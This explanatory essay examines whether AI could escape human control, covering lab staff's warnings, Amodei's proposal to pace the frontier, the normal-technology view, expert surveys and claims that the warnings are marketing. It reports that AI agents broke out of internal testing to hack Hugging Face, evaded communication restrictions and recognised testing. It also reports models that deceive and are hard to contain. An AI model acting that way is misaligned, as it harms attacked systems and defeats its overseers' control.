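Coxon's proposed remedy went further than the July statement. He wrote that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that a private company should not be the one to launch humanity into the final stage of AI development. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that goes through the thread, reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's about one million.

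Views measure attention, and X can count the same person more than once. The argument was also not new, as Lichtenberg points out. Timing may partly explain its reach, since by September many Americans were already angry at AI companies over data centres and electricity prices. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for how a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

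The replies from people still working at the labs are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, safety researchers at Anthropic, also backed Coxon, whose account Benton called "broadly accurate". Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also gave warnings, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

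Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody can calculate such a probability from past cases. It covers ten years, whereas Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", about four years away. It is unclear from Hubinger's "we" how many colleagues agree with him. His remark about the missing plan is stronger evidence than his number, because he runs the research that would have to produce a plan and had little to gain by admitting that it hadn't.

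Members of both parties in Congress responded within about two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first", Axios reported. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell" and said guardrails were needed. Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, although paddo notes that he had already been drafting one. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The politicians agreed much more about the danger than the remedy, since Cruz's guardrails could be far milder than Sanders's pause.

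### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that weekend, eight months after dismissing a substantial slowdown as untenable. In it, he wrote that companies must improve AI models more slowly. He then told CNN, in an interview that paddo quotes, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was recursive self-improvement. He thought it could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which some agents had sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by secretly controlling huge numbers of computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.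 This forecast assumed that capability would rise quickly while alignment stayed about as poor as it had been in July.

Amodei also explained why he had not favoured a slowdown in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. He had wondered what researchers would do with the extra time, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, models had become an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them to advance alignment.

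Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. The second would need government support, partly because some forms of coordination between rival companies raise legal problems.

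The first step does not slow anything down by itself. Evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping to a limit, but somebody has to set it. Still, the step addresses each company's reluctance to go first, since a rival's promise to slow down is more credible if an outsider can check it.

Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but differed over what to do and who should decide. Coxon was willing to consider a ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of a company that was winning the race, though he reported that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Amodei did call on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's first step, but until they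 do, each company decides for itself how far to go.

### Unreleased models and unnamed sources

By November, the argument inside the companies had shifted to unreleased models. On 24 November, Mills reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates.

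The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released. Rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had surprised even researchers and left the models "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control" during internal testing. The models had not yet reached the point of surpassing people in virtually every field. But one researcher said that if companies built models smarter than their makers, those models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many existing safety methods would stop working.

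Staff and others in the field were debating three options. Companies could continue releasing frontier models to the public when they judged them safe enough. They could keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps giving outsiders access to some of the models' abilities through products for business, science and mathematics. Or they could stop training new frontier models.

Keeping a model internal would make it harder for criminals to misuse, but would protect much less against a model its own developers cannot contain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in an internal test. Keeping models internal would also leave a few companies in control of the most capable systems and let fewer outsiders examine them. Stopping training would do nothing about the models that already exist.

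OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. It also said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and it pointed to a delay in training a recent model. In the replies that Mills quoted, neither company denied that its unreleased models were hard to control, but this doesn't confirm that they were, because companies often decline to discuss what they have not released.

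Testimony from this many people makes it very unlikely that one or two disgruntled employees invented the alarm. It is also consistent with what others have said publicly. In September, Hubinger had quoted Amodei's essay and written that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for industry-wide limits on AI development.

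Unnamed sources cannot show how common a view is, because two dozen people are a small share of the two companies' staff, and some of those who described the debate worked elsewhere. Readers also cannot tell which sources had used the models and which had only heard about them from colleagues, or whether any had a personal stake in the argument. "Impossible to contain" could mean anything from a model getting through a badly configured barrier to the more serious problem of one defeating the best barrier its developers can build. Test results, documents, or evaluators who work inside the companies and are free to publish their findings could settle such questions.

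### Disagreement among lab staff

Amodei is the most prominent of those who think the problem can be fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November 2026, he argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

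Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent does not contradict this, because a person can think that disaster is quite likely on the current path and that better choices would make it unlikely. The two men do seem to differ on how much of a solution already exists, since Amodei lists methods that could work while Hubinger says there is no plan yet for superintelligence.

Others want training to stop. Some of Mills's sources doubted that researchers would find a way to control the most advanced models. If researchers fail, each stronger model brings the danger closer, however carefully a company trains it. Amodei's case for pacing gives these critics some support, because if current models are as valuable for alignment research as he says, researchers could study them for years without training anything more powerful. His main answer is that authoritarian states would not wait. The disagreement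 therefore depends partly on whether governments could agree to stop and check that others had done so.

People who agree about the danger can disagree about whether to work at a frontier company. Hubinger and Coxon both thought AI could kill everyone, but Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left. Amodei argues that a careful company pushes its rivals to improve. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. But he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

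Lab staff who are not alarmed have said much less publicly. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, and several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These descriptions come from people who were more worried than those they describe, and may be unfair. People who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to resign, sign a letter or call a reporter over it, so news coverage probably makes lab staff look more alarmed than they are on average.

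Worried staff also have reasons to keep quiet, such as their jobs, shares and confidentiality agreements. Nearly a quarter of those who signed the July statement on its first day withheld their names, and Coxon said that senior people who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. A confidential survey could show which effect is larger, but Karger and colleagues did not ask lab staff about control.

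## Experts who hold that AI remains a controllable tool

### Wiener and Samuel

Some people who know the technology well also see AI as a controllable tool. Arthur Samuel, who had built a learning machine, was calmer than Norbert Wiener in their 1960 dispute. Wiener had named and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago on the dangers of automation, and *Science* published a version of it the following May.

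In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the view, which he ascribed to "the man in the street", that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody put it in, so people can always step in and correct it. He accepted that people could probably understand any machine they built, given enough time, but argued that a fast machine may finish its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing. Its operator may be able to turn it off but not realize until too late that he should. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

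Wiener drew much of his evidence from checkers programs like Samuel's. Samuel had reported that his program needed only 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than he did. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter in a position, but did not tell it how much each feature should count, or even whether it was good or bad. Wiener thought such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

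Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down. He thought that believing otherwise meant believing in magic or regarding the human will as an illusion (reprinted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

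Samuel and Wiener were partly arguing about different things. A bottle factory has no will, but the danger Wiener described requires only a fast machine and a badly stated purpose. Samuel also conceded more than he seems to have meant to with the phrase "subsidiary intentions". Someone who holds the agent view could use the same phrase for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since the score they were pursuing came from their developers.

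Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in draft comments on one of Wiener's early papers, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and accused him of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Yet Samuel believed that the paper had underrated computers, and he expected them to take over many more human tasks. In his view, Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Two decades without a disaster supported Samuel's view of the computers of his time, although most of them ran ordinary programs that did not learn.

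### AI as a normal technology

The most developed modern case for the tool view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they think staying in control requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

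Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between capability, what a system can do, and power, its ability to change the world around it. An agent that can work out the best way to spend a company's money but can't access its accounts has capability without much power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising indefinitely but think people can stop it from turning into dangerous amounts of power.

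They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform people who are using AI themselves. Chess is an exception because fast calculation decides the game, and a human partner now adds almost nothing to a chess program, but they argue that most work is different. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts narrowly and leave people in charge of the whole, which partly answers Wiener. The essay makes two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, because a system that could talk its operators into anything could gain power that nobody meant to give it.

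Slow adoption gives people time to find faults. Inventing a method, building a product on it and changing how an organisation works all take time, and the last usually takes longest. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

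Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest has dated. By Amodei's account, AI now writes most of the code at the big AI companies. Software suits quick adoption because programmers can test code easily and need no regulator's permission to use it, so hospitals and banks may still adopt AI slowly. But quick adoption matters most for control at the AI companies, because the code written there helps to build the next model.

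Narayanan and Kapoor look for ways to control AI that fall between trusting a well-trained model to make its own safety decisions and having a person approve everything it does. They expect universal approval to fail because the person will start approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor will skip the step. The options in between include regular audits, live monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold. Operators can also give an agent only the access its task requires, a rule that security engineers call "least privilege", and arrange its work so that people can undo what it does.

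They argue that companies have commercial reasons to control their AI systems, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety record and outperformed its rivals, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that the market did not discipline social media companies in the same way, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's product. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in an argument that AI will stay under control.

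Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could determine whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also find it implausible that anyone would put a system that takes orders too literally in charge of something important. They argue that if a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and stole them from a shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

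A system that behaves well only until it gains enough power would pass such trials. The essay acknowledges that leading models had already shown some deception, but treats this as "a mere engineering problem" that developers already test for and that AI will help them detect. Worried lab staff disagree most sharply on this point, noting that models can now recognise when they are being tested.

Other academics are also suspicious of grand forecasts. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) compares predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, to alchemists' hopes of a substance that dissolves everything. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that adoption is slow and that test scores can mislead, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact while denying that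 they do.

### The normal-technology case in 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 weaken this case less than one might expect. The argument that AI's effects will be slow is compatible with sudden advances in AI methods, because it depends on what happens after a method exists. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) even warned readers persuaded of the thesis by GPT-5's disappointing launch that they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute the thesis.

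Misuse is a harder problem for them. In May 2026 they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of AI's effect on jobs but not of its dangers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they acknowledged that slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, who don't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They did not expect a smooth transition, and wrote that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids "will be at real risk".

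Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could pay experts to find and fix weaknesses in hospital computers, or make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders more carefully. They prefer this to restricting models because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain little time. But their confidence in control depends partly on defences that nobody has built yet, and they admit that the American government is bad at this kind of patient, many-sided work and has done little of it.

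The attack on Hugging Face two months later tested the argument more directly. The 2025 essay said that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. Yet OpenAI's agents were still under evaluation inside the company when they broke out, so slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection. The essay also said that unreliable systems would fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted them with more. The agents did fail in such a setting, but it did not contain them. The essay predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score would prove "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the open-ended real world, but these agents were effective enough to hack another company.

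People who hold the tool view can still explain the attack in a way that fits it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that all companies should rethink how they secure AI agents, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had been recommending. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) groups the attack with other industrial failures. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that arises from the way the parts of a complex system interact. The comparison is not very comforting, because Perrow called these accidents normal on the grounds that he thought some systems would keep producing them whatever precautions their operators took.

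Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded at length on 14 September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They counted several of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as losses of control, using the phrase more loosely than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does. They noted that hundreds of agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, and that other OpenAI agents had attacked a software repository or had communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions on doing so. They wrote that AI safety researchers had largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment, and offered their own view as "a middle ground" between those researchers and cybersecurity specialists.

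Narayanan and Kapoor have held since 2025 that the main defences should lie outside the model. Their position depends on whether those defences can hold against agents skilled at breaking into computers. They argue that defenders will have equally good AI and better access to their own systems. OpenAI had both advantages in July and the agents still got out, although one failure doesn't show that better barriers would fail too.

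### Powerful AI that people still control

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual idea of superintelligence, but some experts expect AI to far exceed human ability and still think people will control it. The best known is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom now warn of catastrophe. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent.

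In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. In their view, people seek dominance and fear death because they evolved to, and a machine would have such drives only if somebody built them in. LeCun also regards large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, as a poor route to human-level intelligence. He has proposed systems that plan their actions to meet objectives set by their designers, including safety limits.

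According to the argument from instrumental convergence, a machine doesn't need evolved drives to resist interruption, because being interrupted would keep it from reaching its goal, whatever the goal is. LeCun answers that designers can write limits into the objective. They would still face Wiener's problem of stating a purpose correctly, and LeCun's answer offers little reassurance about today's frontier models, because companies don't build them to his design. His 2023 estimate also predates the agents of 2026, so it can't be read as a judgement on them.

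*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a more alarming belief in control, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, superintelligence may arrive within a few years and give whoever builds it first overwhelming military and economic power. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays are among the paper's main sources for it. Adherents see AI as the most dangerous tool ever made, but still a tool, because they assume the winner will be able to control it. If the winner could not, winning the race would bring no advantage. To illustrate this assumption, the paper quotes OpenAI's earlier plan to solve superintelligence alignment within four years, in which the company said it was optimistic but "not guaranteed to succeed".

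### How common the tool view is among AI experts

Severin Field's survey gives some idea of how widely experts share these beliefs. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Field didn't report how many worked at frontier companies, so the industry responses can't be treated as the views of staff at those companies.

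Field used the Claude model to extract the main objections to worrying about AI from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, then turned them into nine survey statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For six of the statements, the table gives the share of each group who agreed and the group's average score.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
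|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
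| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The tool view has substantial support in this sample, but less than half agreed with any of the statements expressing it. Academics and industry staff leaned slightly against the claim that people can always turn AI off, and almost all safety researchers rejected it.

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters, which he called "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Respondents who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could turn AIs off and that others overstated the risks. They also generally wanted AGI sooner. Those who wanted it "soon" averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

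The clusters are tendencies, and many people must fall between them. Given the percentages, at least a fifth of respondents thought both that others overstate catastrophic risks and that AI researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, just as an engineer may think a bridge is unlikely to collapse and still want it inspected.

The group averages are uncertain because they seem to come from few people. Nine percent of the 111 respondents would be about ten safety researchers, but every average reported for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered these questions. The industry averages are consistent with 14 respondents. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded Field's study, so they may have been more alike than safety researchers in general. People who care about AI safety may also have been more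 willing to respond. Field ran the survey before the incidents and mathematical results of 2026, which could have changed answers to several of the questions.

One respondent wrote that language models lacked the reasoning ability needed to "synthesise new knowledge". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since made that objection outdated. The respondent also claimed that such models have no objectives of their own, which is still disputed.

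### Whether the unconcerned are merely uninformed

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Another term in the survey, "scalable oversight", refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among respondents who knew it well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

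The study's abstract overstates this ignorance. It gives 21 percent as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper that is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. In Field's table, 37 percent knew at least a little about it, and more must have heard of it.

The relationship is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that others overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Only about a quarter of respondents knew scalable oversight well, so the 15 percent amounts to three or four people. The correlation also does not show which came first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Knowing a field's terms is not evidence that its claims are true, since believers in astrology probably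 know more of its vocabulary than sceptics do.

The most concerned respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about machine learning practice, and safety researchers were less familiar with technical ideas such as Markov random fields, which model how many uncertain quantities depend on one another. Inferring that they fear AI because they don't understand how it works would be as weak as Field's inference. A person can understand a system's mathematics without knowing how it will behave when it has a goal and access to the internet, and the reverse is also true.

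Field also tested whether information changes people's views. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, the software engineer Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article about AI misuse that did not mention AGI or extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Their answers moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. No text had a clearly larger effect than another, although readers found Russell's the most convincing. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading a text for less than five minutes is also a poor test of how knowing a field affects people's views.

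Among the readers who gave reasons for resisting, one objected to extending a trend line indefinitely, since by that logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length that physics allows. More reading in AI safety might not settle this disagreement about evidence.

The most prominent defenders of the tool view know the arguments for the agent view and reject them, so ignorance is an even weaker explanation for their position. LeCun has argued publicly with Russell about whether machines would resist being turned off, and Narayanan and Kapoor discuss both the paperclip scenario and models that fake good behaviour.

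## The charge that the warnings are marketing

Other critics focus more on the motives of people who warn that AI could escape control than on their argument. A company can benefit from the belief that its frontier models are dangerous. About a quarter of Americans in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders talk of human extinction as marketing.

### Danger as a selling point

AI companies spend enormous sums on an unproven business, so they need investors to believe in the technology's power. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that warnings of extinction help with this, because software that could wipe out civilisation seems capable of routine work such as answering customers' emails. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", but he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

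Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, made a similar point about incidents. When a company discloses that its agents broke through a restriction, it may be showing off without meaning to, because nobody fears losing control of a weak model. She thought investors might even pay more for a company whose models seemed dangerous, according to *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

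The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts as true and presents them as dangers. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* illustrates the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta wants investors to believe that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, a claim Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". Critics who warn the public that Meta has this power are repeating the company's sales claim.

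In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply similar reasoning to AI. They describe "boosters", who expect AI to bring paradise, and "doomers", who expect it to bring ruin, as two sides of the same coin. According to Eye magazine's reviewer, they think doomers add to the hype by exaggerating the importance and value of the AI industry. Scroll.in's reviewer concluded that while people argue about an all-powerful AI, technology companies keep control of how AI develops.

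Criti-hype is a fault only if the original boast is false. If a technology is as powerful as its makers claim, people are right to warn about it, so the claims still have to be checked. Bender and Hanna's book went to press in late 2024. Since then, a mathematician at Anthropic has used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's computers. Together these events make it hard to dismiss the claims about AI's power as invented, though neither shows that AI could end humanity. They also give companies less reason to use the warnings as advertising, because a company that can show investors a famous theorem gains little by adding that its models might kill everyone.

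Frightening people also carries commercial risks. In September, Axios reported that AI companies were panicking about public hostility, and that their worst case was both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the election. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recalls that in June the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A company that advertises danger makes such measures easier to justify.

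### Rules that suit the leaders

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Strict safety rules can have this effect because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford testers, auditors and lawyers, while a start-up may not be able to. Developers of open-weight models have a further problem because they cannot monitor copies that run on other people's computers. Trent (2026) made the accusation against Anthropic in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, three days after Amodei's September essay. He called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and said that the word "frontier" in the company's proposal "functions like a moat".

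Karpf makes a more careful version of the charge. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. For example, they would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather see existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

Some of Amodei's requests do not fit the charge well. In November he argued that any federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). An industry seeking protection would normally prefer a single lenient national standard. He also wrote that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from lawsuits.

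Anthropic's lobbying may not fit this account. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, accused the company of working to weaken AI safety bills. A company could both capture regulation and weaken safety bills if it backed the rules it already meets and opposed the rest. Neither would show that the danger is imaginary, because an industry can capture the regulation of a real hazard.

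### Why those who warn keep building

Many people think the companies' conduct shows that the warnings are insincere. They reason that someone who truly believed a product might kill everyone would not make it. Karpf applies this reasoning to Anthropic's share listing, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. The Center also complained that in February Anthropic had dropped the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause on its own.

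The signatories disagree about AI itself. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity. People like Soares think the danger is real and object to a company making it part of its brand.

Amodei's first reason for building AI is its benefits. In his September essay he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also argues that authoritarian states would not wait. He believes Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company, because a careful company puts pressure on its rivals. He calls this pressure a "Race to the Top".

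This reasoning allows someone to fear AI and still build it without contradiction. It is also very convenient, because every competitor can offer a version of it, and together the competitors create the race that each says it cannot stop alone.

People who take the risk seriously have criticized the reasoning too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company racing for the lead induces others to race toward superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think copying them makes up for the added racing. He also points to Amodei's admission that the approach works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

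Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disputes the claim that pausing is infeasible. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He thinks careful work at American companies would probably not be enough, because the US lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China's government was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

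Anthropic's offer to pause is conditional on rivals at or near the frontier verifiably doing the same, Tom's Hardware reported. That makes sense if a lone pause would only hand the lead to somebody less careful, but the offer requires nothing of Anthropic until the others agree. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that safe AI was impossible is also hard to rely on, because the company making that judgement would lose enormously by stopping. Still, even plain hypocrisy would not make the warnings false.

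### What the warnings cost

A warning is more likely to be sincere if the speaker gives something up to make it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives this example and adds that Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned. The amount Coxon gave up is a guess, but he certainly left a well-paid career.

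Other warnings come from people with no company to promote. Yoshua Bengio, an academic, began campaigning in 2023 and said he regretted his life's work. Geoffrey Hinton had a stake, but he gave up his job at Google before speaking out. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but the survey makes it very hard to argue that companies invented the fear.

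Amodei's concern about AI predates Claude. In October 2013, before he had worked in the technology industry, he took part in a debate about the risks of superintelligence whose transcript runs to 62 pages. This is good evidence that he means what he says, although a belief he has held for years can still become useful to his business.

The companies' warnings have often coincided with their commercial plans. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that within one fortnight around the start of June, both companies called for a slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public. Anthropic made its appeal in a post about AI that improves itself. According to Fortune (2026), the company revealed in the post that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much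 code per quarter as before 2025. Figures that might alarm a safety researcher would probably also please investors.

The September warnings did not deter investors either. Two months later Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had ever raised in a share listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But the timing is weak evidence that the company planned the warnings around the listing. When companies release models every few months and spend most of a year preparing to go public, almost any warning they issue will fall close to some commercial event.

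Both companies have also accepted delays. OpenAI told the Associated Press in September that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

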